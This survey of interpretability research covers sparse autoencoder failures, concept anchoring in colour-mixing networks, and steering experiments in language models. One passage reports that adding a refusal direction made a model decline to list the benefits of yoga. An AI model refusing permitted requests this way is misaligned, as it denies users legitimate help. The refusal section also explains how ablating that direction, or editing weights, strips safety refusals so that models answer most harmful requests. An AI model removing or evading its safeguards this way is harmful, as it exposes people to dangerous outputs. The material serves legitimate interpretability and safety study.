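Concepts in language also tend to occur together, as "Canada" and "country" do. Experimenters can give synthetic features this property without adding superposition. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) uses such features to test sparse autoencoders. Anyone who trains a sparse autoencoder has to choose the average number of dictionary directions it may use per input. Most researchers had treated this number as a matter of preference, trading simplicity against accuracy.

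The smallest test had five features at right angles in 20 dimensions. Each was active 40% of the time, so two were active on average, and one of them, f₀, tended to occur with each of the other four. A sparse autoencoder that could use two directions per input recovered all five features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then started another autoencoder at the correct answer but let it use an average of only 1.8 directions per input. Training moved it away from that answer and mixed some of f₀ into the directions for the other four features. When f₀ tended not to occur with the others, the autoencoder mixed in a negative amount of f₀ instead.

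A larger test, with 50 features in 100 dimensions and 11 active on average, showed why. When limited to five directions per input, the trained autoencoder had a mean squared error of 2.73, while a dictionary of the true features had an error of 4.88. Training to reduce error therefore moves the dictionary away from the true features, and a researcher choosing between the two by error would reject the correct one. Too low a limit caused mixing in every direction. Too high a limit also caused mixing, but left many directions correct. Raising a low limit to the correct value later in training did not fully repair the damage.

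For suppression, a wrong direction is worse than a correct one that overlaps with another concept's. Suppose the autoencoder's direction for f₁ is really f₁ + 0.3f₀, scaled to length 1. Suppressing it removes about 8% of f₀, much as suppressing rain weakened taxes. But it also turns a pure f₁ into 0.08f₁ − 0.28f₀. This leaves a trace of the target and a negative amount of an unrelated concept, which may not mean anything to the network. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that mixtures like this help explain why steering language models with sparse autoencoders often gives disappointing results.

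They looked for an indirect sign of the same failure in Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, a small language model from Meta. In the toy, directions that had absorbed parts of the same features became more similar to one another, and the average similarity was lowest at the correct limit on directions per input. In both language models, similarity rose sharply when the limit fell below about 200. The directions also worked best as probes at a limit of about 200. Many published sparse autoencoders use fewer than 100 directions per input.

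This is good evidence that very low limits cause mixing in language models too. It is weaker evidence that any particular limit is correct, because one of Gemma's curves was nearly flat over a wide range. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend their measure mainly for ruling out limits that are too low.

In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) had already found a related failure with a more direct check. They trained a sparse autoencoder with a single direction on two features, one of which occurred only when the other did. The direction blended the two features instead of matching the more common one, because a blend reduces the average error. Adding directions to a dictionary that is too small should therefore remove the blended parts from the existing directions.

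Chanin and colleagues tested this by adding 64 directions to sparse autoencoders trained on Gemma-2-2b and continuing the training. For comparison, they trained copies without the added directions on the same text. The old directions shifted along the new ones by more than chance would explain. The effect was largest in small dictionaries but still present in the largest one tested, which had 65,536 directions. The experiment shows directions in a language model changing as predicted from the toy, though it cannot identify the true concepts.

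### Families of concepts

Colour also lacks categories inside categories. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, built synthetic families in which each child's direction is a shared parent direction plus α times a part of its own. A sparse autoencoder can use one direction for each child or a single direction for the parent. Suppose k children are active and each direction in use costs λ. Separate directions reproduce the input exactly and cost λk. The parent's direction costs λ, but loses every child's own part, an error of α²k. The costs are equal when

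λ = α²k / (k − 1).

With α = 0.5, the switch from children to parent happens at λ = 0.5 when two children are active and at about 0.31 when five are. The more children are active together, the more easily a parent such as fruit replaces children such as apple, banana and pear.

The switch came within 15% of the prediction in all 30 synthetic settings. This mostly confirms the algebra, because the check computed the same two quantities for each sample. Trained sparse autoencoders are a harder test, and 12 of 16 switched close to the predicted point. The other four kept a parent direction alongside the children's own parts.

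Zhang and colleagues then looked for the predicted pattern in sparse autoencoders trained on Pythia-160m, a small language model. Families with a lower predicted threshold should have directions closer to the parent than to the children. On families not used to choose the measure, the correlation was −0.61 in one layer and −0.91 in another, and families of randomly grouped words did not show this correlation. The team had originally registered a test of individual directions, but switched to whole families after finding that family size dominated the test's scores. The result is encouraging for families, but it does not show that the formula predicts what happens to any single direction.

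### Changing one property at a time

An experimenter can therefore add crowding, rarity, correlation and family structure to a toy domain separately. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso strengthened only the correlation in SynthSAEBench, the autoencoders' reconstructions improved, but their directions became slightly worse detectors. This result fits the failure in *Sparse but Wrong*.

The properties partly depend on each other. Crowding produces superposition only if the features are rare enough, since otherwise the network drops some of them. Features in a family are always correlated, because a spaniel is never present without a dog, so an experimenter needs a comparison with correlated features that do not form a family. Curved concepts are harder to add. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso hope to include them, but expect it to be difficult to score a dictionary of straight directions against a curve.

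One could test Sparse Concept Anchoring in the same steps, first training the 2022 network on 100 rare, independent features in 64 dimensions, with one feature anchored, and then suppressing that feature. The damage to each other feature should scale with the square of that feature's cosine similarity to the anchor. Repeating the experiment with correlated features, and then with a family of features, would show whether the anchor still captures the whole concept and nothing else.

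Reserving a dimension should increase the overlap among the remaining concepts much less in this network than it did for colour. Taking one dimension away from four raises the typical overlap from 0.50 to 0.58, while taking one from 64 raises it only from 0.125 to 0.126. Reserving 32 of the 64 would raise it to 0.18, so the method might be practical for a few dangerous concepts but still cause too much overlap for a long list.

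## Moving the colour task into a transformer

The colour autoencoder holds each colour in a single list of four or five numbers, so there is only one place to put red. A transformer keeps a separate list for every token and revises each list at every layer. Between July and September 2026, Fraser tested whether an anchor still works in a transformer.

### Equations made of colours

The transformer learns to predict the colour after the equals sign in equations such as "red + blue = purple". Each colour is a single token, which is only an entry in the vocabulary, so nothing in the input shows that red is more like orange than like cyan.

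In the published examples, mixing two colours appears to average their amounts of red, green and blue and round the results. One example is orange + #2c7 = #9a4, which uses the hex codes of web pages, where each digit runs from 0 to f (15). If orange is #f80, the red digits are 15 and 2, which average 8.5 and round to 9. The green digits, 8 and 12, average 10 (written as a), and the blue digits, 0 and 7, average 3.5 and round to 4.

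Fraser's updates on Manifund describe the early experiments that led to this language. In Experiments 2.1.1 and 2.1.2, the models read both colour names and hex codes one character at a time. The larger models could mix a name with a code, but could not answer new equations with a name. Adding entries such as "#f00 = red" did not help, and Fraser later concluded that the vocabulary had contained too few names.

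Experiment 2.1.3 dropped the hex codes, which had let the model mix each channel separately, and gave every colour its own token. Fraser compared vocabularies of 27, 64, 216 and 4,096 colours. With 216 colours (six levels each of red, green and blue), there are 216 × 216 = 46,656 possible pairs. The model answered held-out equations, which combine familiar colours in pairs that never appeared in training, almost perfectly. This is a harder test of generalisation than the autoencoder's validation colours, since each of those lay in a small gap between training colours.

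The model has four layers and a 64-dimensional residual stream. Its design follows nGPT, a transformer that keeps every state (the list of numbers at one token and one depth) at length 1. Fraser and Wielopolski had cited nGPT as evidence that fixed-length representations, like those in their autoencoder, also work in language models. Fraser tried the design on ordinary text before using it for colours, and after some bug fixes it performed well.

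### Recovering the cube

Fraser tested what the model had learned about colour by fitting linear probes to its embeddings, the states that tokens start with before the first layer. A linear probe estimates the amount of red, for instance, as a weighted sum of the embedding's 64 numbers plus a constant. With 65 adjustable numbers and only 216 colours, a probe could fit some structure by chance. Fraser therefore fitted each probe to 215 colours, used it to decode the one left out, and repeated this for every colour. The estimates for the left-out colours formed a recognisable RGB cube.

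The model never received an RGB value, but building the cube helps it solve the equations. Two similar reds produce nearly the same answer with any partner, so the model can handle both with the same weights if their states are similar. A cube can exist among states of length 1 because the probe reads only three directions, and the other 61 dimensions can take up the remaining length.

Before anchoring, every colour was nearly at a right angle to the first axis, as expected for unrelated directions in 64 dimensions. Fraser took this as a good sign because it meant that the axis was almost unused and the model had plenty of room to arrange the other colours without it.

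### One label for a whole equation

An equation has about five tokens, and each token has a state at the embedding and after each of the four layers. This gives about 25 states, compared with one in the autoencoder. Any of them could carry information about red, including those at the equals sign, three tokens after the word "red".

Fraser labelled whole equations because people are more likely to label real text by topic, such as marking a paragraph as being about protein synthesis, than to mark the word that matters. A label on "red + blue = purple" means only that the equation contains red.

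The labelling rule appears to be the same as the autoencoder's, applied to one of the two colours in each equation, and pure red again gets a label 8% of the time. Under that rule, the label rates of all 216 colours add up to 3.207 times the rate for pure red, so pure red should supply 1/3.207 = 31% of the labels, and 0.08 × 3.207 / 216 = 0.12% of equations should get a label. Fraser reports exactly these figures. The ten reddest colours together supply 85% of the labels. Pure red's share is higher than in the autoencoder, where it was about 17%, because the coarser grid has fewer colours close to red.

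Only two of the autoencoder's penalties remain, and the anchor again lies along the first axis. The anchor penalty (1 minus a state's cosine similarity to the anchor) applies to labelled equations, and the anti-subspace penalty applies to all equations.

### The anchor pulls in every colour

Before running each anchoring experiment, Fraser recorded its method, hypotheses and success criteria in the project's public code history. Several hypotheses failed, which is some evidence that they were real predictions.

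Experiment 2.1.6 used the anchor penalty alone, averaged over every state in a labelled equation. Red could be decoded where Fraser wanted it, but the rest of the colour space moved towards the anchor too. In the autoencoder, an anchor without repulsion had been enough to put red in place and leave lime and purple at right angles to it.

The equation-level label probably explains the difference. In "red + blue = purple", the penalty pulls on blue, the plus sign and the equals sign as hard as it pulls on red. If partners are random, each colour is sometimes paired with red, so the penalty occasionally pulls on every colour, and it pulls on the plus and equals signs in every labelled equation. Nothing in Experiment 2.1.6 countered this pull, and moving all the colours together reduces accuracy only slightly as long as they remain distinct from one another.

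A uniform pull also conflicts with the task. If every state in a red equation reached the anchor exactly, the state at the equals sign would be the same whatever red's partner was, and the model could not give the right answer. Its accuracy stayed high, so at least some states must have stopped short of the anchor. A state with an alignment of 0.9 still has √(1 − 0.9²) ≈ 0.44 of its length in the other 63 dimensions, which is enough to encode an answer, but also enough to encode a second copy of red. In the autoencoder, the fixed length ruled out a second copy when a colour was exactly at the anchor, but here it rules one out only within an individual state that reaches the anchor.

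Experiment 2.1.7 tested two remedies separately and together. One restored the anti-subspace penalty. The other applied the anchor penalty only to the first colour in the equation, which at that stage decided the label. Both reduced the drift, but restricting the anchor worked better, and combining the two gave some further improvement. However, restricting the anchor requires knowing which token carries the concept, and a developer working with ordinary text would not know that.

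Experiment 2.1.8 varied the strength of the repulsion and how late in training it faded. Keeping the repulsion strong for longer was the first setting to stop the general drift while preserving the gap between red and the other colours. It remained unclear whether the colours between red and the rest had sensible intermediate alignments, a property Fraser calls grading.

### A penalty that selects its own token

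Experiment 2.1.9 looked for a way to concentrate the pull on the right token without identifying it in advance. Fraser replaced the average over positions with a soft minimum, so that the states already closest to the anchor receive most of the pull. The function, called mellowmax, comes from Asadi and Littman (2016), in *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning*. For n values x₁ to xₙ it is

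mm(x) = (1/ω) × ln[(1/n) × (e^(ωx₁) + … + e^(ωxₙ))].

The parameter ω sets how selective the function is. As ω approaches 0 the result approaches the ordinary average, and as ω becomes large and negative it approaches the smallest value. The share of the pull that each position receives is the function's derivative,

share of position i = e^(ωxᵢ) / (e^(ωx₁) + … + e^(ωxₙ)).

The table gives made-up distances from the anchor for the four states before the answer. With ω = −2, the four exponentials are 0.449, 0.165, 0.135 and 0.202. Their average is 0.238, whose natural logarithm is −1.436, and dividing by −2 gives a penalty of 0.72. The ordinary average of the distances is 0.775.

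| Token | Distance from anchor | Share of pull, ordinary average | Share, ω = −2 | Share, ω = −10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | 0.4 | 25% | 47% | 97% |
| + | 0.9 | 25% | 17% | 0.7% |
| blue | 1.0 | 25% | 14% | 0.2% |
| = | 0.8 | 25% | 21% | 1.8% |

Asadi and Littman designed mellowmax to replace the Boltzmann softmax, a weighted average that could prevent a learning program's estimates from settling. Mellowmax also suits anchoring because its shares are never negative, so moving any state towards the anchor never raises the penalty. But under the Boltzmann softmax, with distances of 0.2 and 1.0 and the parameter set to −5, moving the farther state closer would slightly raise the penalty, so training would push that state away.

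In Experiment 2.1.9, the pull at the embedding settled on the first colour even though nothing directed it there. The grading improved, and colours unlike red aligned with the axis about as little as in models with no anchor. Most of the alignment was at the first colour in the deeper layers too, although Fraser is unsure whether that is the best position there.

The pull settled on red rather than on the plus or equals sign, even though both signs appear in every labelled equation, probably because of the repulsion. The repulsion acts on every state in every equation, while the anchor acts on only 0.12% of equations overall but on 8% of those that begin with pure red. The signs are therefore pushed away from the axis for almost all of training, while red is pulled back in a much larger share of the equations it begins.

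Only the softest pooling Fraser tried kept the colours graded in every run. Chance differences between states before training may explain this. If one state starts at a distance of 0.9 and another at 1.1, the closer one gets e² ≈ 7.4 times as much pull with ω = −10, but only 1.5 times as much with ω = −2. A selective minimum could therefore lock onto the wrong token before the labels have had much effect.

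In Experiment 2.1.10, either colour could trigger the label, so red might be on either side of the plus sign. The pull acted on the red token in each equation, and the result was as selective as in a version that was given the position. This is the most useful of the six experiments for anyone planning to label text, because a penalty that had learned to favour the first position would have failed it.

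The search was still easier than it would be in language. Fraser noted after Experiment 2.1.3 that a language with one token per concept is a poor test of a transformer, since the colour cube is already present before the first layer. Experiment 2.1.4 therefore gave colours meaningless four-letter names, as in "vsqv + tefq = mnih", and the model learned those well too, but the anchoring experiments went back to single tokens. An embedding table has one row for each token, so training can reduce much of the anchor penalty just by moving red's row. A concept such as flattery has no row, so the model has to assemble it from several words. Repeating Experiment 2.1.10 with the four-letter names would test whether the pull also works on a concept that appears only after some computation.

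### The shape of the grading

A steering experiment depends on how alignment falls off from red to the other colours. Fraser scored this falloff against a target based on the pattern of damage in the autoencoder, but the plots looked more like a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that stays low for colours unlike red, rises steeply, and levels off near red.

This matters because the autoencoder's square law relied on alignment roughly equalling similarity. Orange, for example, has a similarity to red of 0.67. If its alignment were also 0.67, suppression would cause 0.67² = 45% as much squared movement as for red. If a sigmoid raised its alignment to 0.9, the figure would be 81%. An experimenter could still predict the movement by measuring each colour's alignment, but no longer from the colour alone.

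Fraser spent little time on the ideal curve, reasoning that what matters is how well one can steer the model. It is reasonable to work on steering first, but the transformer experiments have so far confirmed only the placement of red, not the relation that made the autoencoder's damage predictable.

### Dropping parts of the recipe

By this stage the training recipe contained schedules and weights from several earlier experiments, and nobody knew which were necessary. Experiment 2.1.11 replaced the schedules with constants and shortened the training, then searched over the remaining settings, which were the anchor's weight, the selectivity of the pooling and the amount of repulsion.

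The anchor could have a constant weight, and half the passes through the training data were unnecessary. But the repulsion needed its schedule, because a constant repulsion with the same total over training lost the grading.

A rough calculation suggests why. If we count only the two penalties at a colour's own token and hold both weights constant, they balance at an alignment proportional to how often that colour gets a label. Under the labelling rule, (1, 0.2, 0) gets a label 43% as often as pure red, and (1, 0.4, 0) 17% as often. If pure red settled at an alignment of 0.96, these two colours would settle at 0.41 and 0.16, whereas the similarity formula gives them 0.87 and 0.73. A constant repulsion would thus make alignment fall off as steeply as label frequency. When the repulsion fades, the task has more influence over where the neighbours go.

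The same reasoning may explain why the anchor doesn't need a schedule. The balance between the two penalties is what matters, and changing one penalty is enough to change that balance. Fraser and Wielopolski had varied both penalties in the autoencoder and found no fixed strengths that worked. However, Experiment 2.1.11 does not show that the autoencoder's anchor schedule was unnecessary, because both the task and the network had changed.

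Sparse, noisy labels carried over to the transformer with little change, covering 0.12% of equations compared with 0.09% of colour samples in the autoencoder. Repulsion became more important because it also had to keep the other colours away from the anchor. In the autoencoder, it only had to reserve a dimension for deletion.

### What the accuracy figure can hide

Every anchored version that Fraser reports scored within 0.02 of the unanchored model's accuracy, on a scale where 1 means every predicted colour is exactly right. Fraser also looked for the point at which anchoring starts to harm the task, and ran the main experiments at settings well below it. Probes recovered the RGB cube about as well as they did without anchoring, though that comparison was noisy.

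These results show that the anchor did not disrupt colour mixing in general, but they are less informative about red. Pure red appears on at least one side of the plus sign in only 431 of the 46,656 possible pairs, or 0.9%, so a model could get all of those wrong and still score within 0.02 of the baseline. Accuracy on the red equations alone is a better check. A removal experiment needs this measurement anyway, because if the model never learned to mix red, there is no ability to remove.

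A probe that reads all 64 numbers cannot show whether red is represented only at its anchor or elsewhere as well. To test this, one could delete the first number from every state and fit a new probe to the remaining 63. If the new probe still identified pure red reliably, those numbers would also encode red.

### Suppressing red in an equation

The September update on Manifund leaves all interventions to the next stage. Fraser expects suppression or weight ablation to reduce accuracy on red equations to near chance and leave accuracy on the others unchanged.

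Even if red were completely removed, "nearly random" accuracy on red equations could be about 4%, higher than the 0.5% expected from a blind guess among the 216 possible answers. The model could still use the other colour in the equation to narrow the answer. If mixing averages and rounds each channel, knowing one colour is enough to guess each channel of the answer correctly about a third of the time, and therefore all three about one time in 27.

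Scoring only exact answers also gives a coarse measure of partial damage. Suppose suppression makes the model treat red as middle grey. Red + blue then comes out near (0.25, 0.25, 0.75) instead of (0.5, 0, 0.5), an error of 0.25 in each channel. The grid's levels are 0.2 apart, so the answer is probably wrong. For a colour with less red, the shift may be small enough that rounding removes it. To check the autoencoder's square law, Fraser would need to measure how far the predicted colour moves as well as whether it is right.

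Suppression also has to happen early enough. The model produces its answer at the equals sign, so attention has to bring information about both colours there. Suppressing the red token after this has happened is too late, because the information about red has already reached the equals sign. Suppressing red at the embedding avoids the problem when every colour has one token, but it would not with the four-letter names, because no single letter represents red.

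According to *SCA2*, by z0u (Fraser's GitHub username), the next experiments will also anchor an operation, such as addition, instead of a property such as redness. The language will need several ways of mixing colours, so that the model has to distinguish them. The soft minimum could make this difficult, because the easiest state to pull is probably that of the operator's own token. An anchor there might hold the symbol for an operation without the computation it starts.

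In a further task, the model will mark completed equations as true or false. Fraser wants to know whether suppression can stop the model from completing red equations but still let it check them, as a small analogue of a model that recognises a harmful behaviour but cannot produce it. If the model reads red from the same direction in both tasks, suppressing that direction everywhere should impair both. Success would therefore seem to require either different representations of red for the two tasks or suppression at only some positions and layers.

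### Two vocabularies, two kinds of red

Experiment 2.1.5, which came before the anchoring, gives an example of one concept with two representations. Fraser trained a model on colour names and hex codes, but never put both in the same equation. The model learned to mix colours in each vocabulary, but probes at every depth showed that it treated a named colour as a single concept, while it represented and computed a hex colour one channel at a time.

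This is unsurprising given how hex codes are spelled. To write the first digit of a hex answer, the model needs only the two red digits, and it can then move on to green. In Experiment 2.1.2, the probes picked up red, green and blue one after another as the model wrote out a code. But when the answer is a colour name, the model needs all three amounts before it can choose the token.

A second version of the model also trained on equations that combined names with codes. It learned to mix colours across the two vocabularies, but the representations of names and codes stayed separate. This is the more worrying result for anchoring, because a model can use two forms of a concept together without merging them. Testing whether the model understands that "red" and "#f00" are the same colour would not reveal that it stores them differently.

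Larger models sometimes do the same. In *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, Howe and Wingate (2026) found that language models can fail to connect different presentations of one concept, such as a fact stated in English and Swahili or a function written in two programming languages. In the worst case, the model learns a separate representation of the concept for each presentation.

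By contrast, the results in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, by Dumas, Wendler and colleagues, suggest that language models represent concepts independently of any one language. They took internal states from models translating a word, inserted them into a different translation prompt, and found that the output language enters the state at an earlier layer than the concept does. The two findings are compatible, because a model could share common nouns across languages while keeping less closely linked material separate. A developer therefore cannot assume that a concept is shared just because some others are.

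Fraser's anchored models used only one vocabulary, so they don't show what would happen to a concept with two forms. An anchor set with labels on named colours might leave the hex version of red untouched, and the model could still mix #f00 after losing "red". Labelling equations of both kinds could still fail to fix this, because a model that handles hex colours one channel at a time may have no single state that represents red for the anchor to pull.

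## Checking which properties language models share

Fraser and Wielopolski could predict the damage from removing red because of how their network arranged its colours. Redness had a direction, similar colours had similar representations, and moving a representation farther changed the output more. Researchers have looked for comparable properties in language models. Finding one does not show that a colour result carries over, because a language model can have the property without its later layers using it. Interventions on the language model must also have the effects expected from the colour network.

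### Colour words

A model trained only on text has to learn from the surrounding words that orange is more like red than like cyan. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) tested how well three early language models did this for 18 common English colour terms. They compared the models with CIELAB, a colour space in which the distance between two colours roughly matches how different they look to people. They placed each term at the average position of the colour samples that 51 people had given that name, and checked whether pairs of terms that were closer in CIELAB were also more similar in the models.

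The models agreed with CIELAB slightly more than chance would explain. On ordinary sentences, the best layer of BERT scored 0.26 on Kendall's τ, which means it ranked two pairs in the same order as CIELAB about 63% of the time, against 50% for guessing. An older method that gives each word a single fixed vector scored 0.23, so most of this structure was already present in much simpler statistics about which words occur together.

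Abdou and colleagues also fitted a linear map from the models' representations to CIELAB coordinates, which explained about 75 percentage points more of the variation than a control with shuffled colours. The design inflates this result. The input for each colour sample was a mixture of the vectors for its names, weighted by how many people chose each name. With only 18 names and over a thousand dimensions, a linear map could recover those weights even if the vectors for the names were random. Some of the information about colour therefore came from the people who named the samples, and the shuffled control would not reveal this.

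Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, tested behaviour instead. They gave GPT-3 the names and RGB codes of the primary and secondary colours and several reds, then asked it to name a code from another part of the colour space, such as the code for navy blue. GPT-3 might have memorised the codes from web pages, so they repeated the test after rotating the whole space, which gave every name a new code but preserved the relations between colours. GPT-3 named 23% of the colours correctly with the real codes, 21% with the rotated ones and 11% when the names were assigned at random.

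The small drop after rotation is good evidence that GPT-3 used relations between colours and not just memorised codes. The scoring was lenient, because "red" counted as correct for "deep tuscan red", which may account for part of the 11%. The much smaller GPT-2 models named only 6% to 11% of the colours correctly with the real codes. They also did worse when the names were assigned at random, scoring 1% to 6%.

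More recently, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) examined the shape of the arrangement in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*. They used an OpenAI model to turn sentences containing colour names into vectors of 3,072 numbers, then reduced the vectors to three dimensions. The colours formed a loop in the order of the colour wheel. This resembles the wheel in Fraser's networks, although the team had first removed dull and very bright colours, so the remaining colours differed mainly in hue. Modell and colleagues called a match between distance along the loop and hue angle only "weakly plausible". For dates of the year, by contrast, distance along the loop correlated at 0.97 with the number of days between dates.

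The largest of these comparisons, *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo, 2026), examined every layer of six models. It compared a table of similarities between colour descriptions in the model with the same table for CIELAB, using a score that is in effect the cosine similarity between the two tables after centring. On samples of 122 English descriptions, the scores for the five text-only models peaked between 0.20 and 0.26, usually at or near the first layer, and fell to between 0.08 and 0.17 by the last.

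Descriptions with a basic colour word, such as "bright red", peaked at 0.31 to 0.41, while those without one, such as "dull teal", peaked at 0.10 or less. Loyola and colleagues take this to mean that basic colour words bring out perceptual structure, but shared words could also explain the result. They averaged the representations of all the tokens in a description, so "light green" and "dark green" would have similar representations at the first layer just because they share a word, and the two colours are also similar.

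The information can be present even when the whole arrangement scores low. In the same study, a probe on Mistral-7B's sixth layer separated warm from cool colours with 96.7% accuracy. A probe can use one direction and ignore thousands of others, while the similarity table combines them all. Anchoring also works with one direction, so the low scores are less discouraging than they look. Loyola and colleagues also argue that layers that match CIELAB better do better on colour tasks, but only 12.5% of their 120 correlations were statistically significant, compared with about 5% expected by chance.

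Language models therefore put hues in roughly the right order without reproducing the distances between them. The colour-mixing transformer recovered the whole RGB cube, but its task rewarded this much more than predicting ordinary text does. None of the four studies removed a colour from a language model, so they don't show whether the damage would spread to orange before yellow, as it did in the toy model. Anyone testing this would have to measure each colour's alignment first, because they could not rely on the colour formula to predict the damage.

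### Refusal as a direction

The evidence for directions is much stronger, and it comes from interventions. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they subtracted the average representation of 128 harmless instructions from that of 128 harmful ones, at every layer and at several token positions. Of the resulting directions, they kept the one that worked best on a separate set of prompts.

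They removed refusal with the subtraction that Fraser and Wielopolski used on red, replacing the anchor with the refusal direction r, scaled to length 1. They applied it at every layer and token position so that no later layer could restore the direction. They subtracted both positive and negative components along r, whereas Fraser's version subtracts only positive ones. Before the subtraction, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions, and afterward they refused far fewer. Adding r made the models refuse more. For example, one model declined to list the benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

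Arditi and colleagues also made the change permanent by editing every matrix W that writes to the residual stream:

W′ = W − r rᵀ W.

If r were the first axis, this would set the first row of each matrix to zero, which is the writing half of the weight ablation in the colour network. The reading weights can stay, because the component along r is already zero. The edit and the subtraction are exactly equivalent, unlike suppression and ablation in the colour autoencoder.

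The basic operation therefore works in models with billions of parameters, without any anchoring beforehand. But deleting the direction left some models able to withhold harmful answers by other means. On a standard set of 159 harmful requests, the edited Llama-2 7B gave harmful answers to 79.9% when it had no system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation) but only 22.6% with its default one. For the 70-billion-parameter version, the rate fell from 62.9% to 4.4%. The system prompt made little difference for Qwen 7B. Arditi and colleagues suspect that the models differ in how they respond to system prompts generally.

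In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) calculated a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, such as declining a request because it is dangerous, because it is incomplete, or because it assumes that the model has a body. Most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, and several were nearly perpendicular.

Adding any of the 11 directions had almost the same effect on how often a model refused, though not on how it phrased the refusal. Removing different directions had different effects. Removing the direction for safety refusals nearly eliminated those refusals, but the models still declined about 30% to 50% of the requests that were incomplete, unsupported or based on a false idea of what the model is.

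Overlap between directions may explain why adding and removing them differ. If two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5, adding a vector of length α along the first raises the reading on the second by 0.5α, and an experimenter can enlarge this effect by increasing α. Suppressing the first removes 0.5² = 25% of the second, and this share cannot be increased, because subtracting more of the first than is present would leave a negative amount of it. Showing that adding a direction produces a behaviour is therefore poor evidence that removing the direction would eliminate the behaviour. The colour experiments tested removal, which is harder than addition.

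*Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises two results from 2025 that add other complications. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of directions, any of which can control refusal. Zhao and colleagues found one direction for whether a request is harmful and another for whether to refuse it, at different token positions. Some prompts that trick a model into answering suppress the refusal direction but leave the harmfulness direction in place. Fraser hopes to build a small version of this separation in a transformer that can no longer complete red equations but can still check them. If Zhao and colleagues are right, chat models already have something like this separation that nobody designed.

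### Days and months on a circle

Days of the week and months form cycles, as hue does. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) searched for such concepts by grouping similar directions from sparse autoencoders. In both GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, it found the days arranged in order around one circle and the months around another.

They then asked questions that require going round the circle, such as which day comes two days after Monday. Llama 3 8B answered 143 of 144 month questions and 29 of 49 weekday questions correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 125 and 31. GPT-2 answered only 10 and 8, so it has both circles but cannot use them, at least for this task.

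To find out whether the larger models used their circles, Engels and colleagues moved the representation of one day to another day's position on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with an average. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire layer with its values from a question about the other day. The circle therefore held enough information for the model to identify the day. The team averaged out the rest of the representation because it might have contained a backup copy of the day, so the experiment does not show that the circle was necessary. The relevant test for removing a concept is the opposite one, which Fraser ran on the colour network by deleting the plane for hue and keeping everything else.

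*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B, when asked for the month six months after August, adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converts 14 to February. Small transformers trained on modular addition rotate the circle instead. Llama's addition happens at layer 18 and relies on 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in the layer, which the model also uses for ordinary sums and for calculations with weekdays and hours.

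The evidence is causal. When the researchers took the part of the state that holds the result of "6 + 8 =" and put it into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. When they put the state from a month question into a sum, the model answered with the corresponding number, or that number plus 100, in over 60% of cases. The model represents the sums with circular patterns that repeat every 2, 5 or 10 steps, which suits decimal numbers, rather than every 12. The circle of months reappeared at the end of the prompt only several layers after the addition.

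This is compatible with the earlier intervention, since moving August to October on the circle would change the number that later reaches the adding neurons. But it is a reason to be careful about generalizing from small networks. A small transformer trained only on modular addition and a language model both have circles, but the calculation that follows is different. The small transformer's training doesn't require any other kind of addition, while the language model has already learned to add ordinary numbers and can reuse that skill.

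Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain how the circles could arise whether or not a model calculates with them. How often two months appear together in text depends only on how far apart they are in the year. The team proved that this regularity is enough to produce a circle in models that learn word vectors, and the predicted shapes matched those in large language models. The circle remained when they removed every sentence that mentioned two months together. Filtering such sentences out of the training data might therefore fail to disrupt a concept's geometry, because its relations to other words could still produce it.

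### What lies between Monday and Tuesday

In the colour network, the oranges lie between red and yellow, which made it possible to check whether damage fell off gradually. It is less clear whether a circle of seven days represents anything between the days. Engels and colleagues saw signs that it does, because phrases such as "very early on Monday" moved the representation slightly towards Sunday.

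Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, also found smooth behaviour along the circle. They drew a curve through the average representations of the seven days in Llama-3.1-8B and moved representations along it, near the end of the network. The model's preferred answer passed through the days in order. Moving representations in a straight line from one day to another cut across the middle of the circle, and probability jumped between days that are not neighbours. For weekdays, the outputs' total deviation from those the model normally produces was 0.34 along the curve and 0.93 along the straight line. For months, it was 0.36 and 1.09. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar advantage for following the curve when steering a model's predictions about numbers.

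Fraser's suppression is a straight-line move towards the centre of the sphere, while repulsion rotates red along the surface, which is more like following the curve. In the colour network, the choice between them made little difference to which colours were degraded, but these results suggest that it could make more difference in a language model.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, doubt that the curve between the days is meaningful. They repeated the steering at layer 2, so the rest of the network still processed the result. The output hardly changed while the representation was near one day, then changed quickly on the way to the next. The smooth transition seems to have depended on intervening close to the output, where changing the representation affects the probabilities fairly directly.

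They also looked for anything that might occupy the gaps between days. Explicit clock times shifted a day's representation by at most 6.3°, compared with 44° to 60° between neighbouring days, and phrases about the weather caused shifts of a similar size. In prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving Wednesday halfway to the next day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it the same distance in a direction off the circle changed the prediction by one to two hours, so the model does represent the time of day, but outside the circle.

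When a prompt said that a flight usually left on Monday but sometimes on Tuesday, the representation moved towards the centre of the circle rather than round towards Tuesday, so uncertainty did not fill the gaps between days either. In tens of thousands of excerpts from web pages, the representations formed seven clusters once the researchers subtracted the shift that each context applied to all the days alike.

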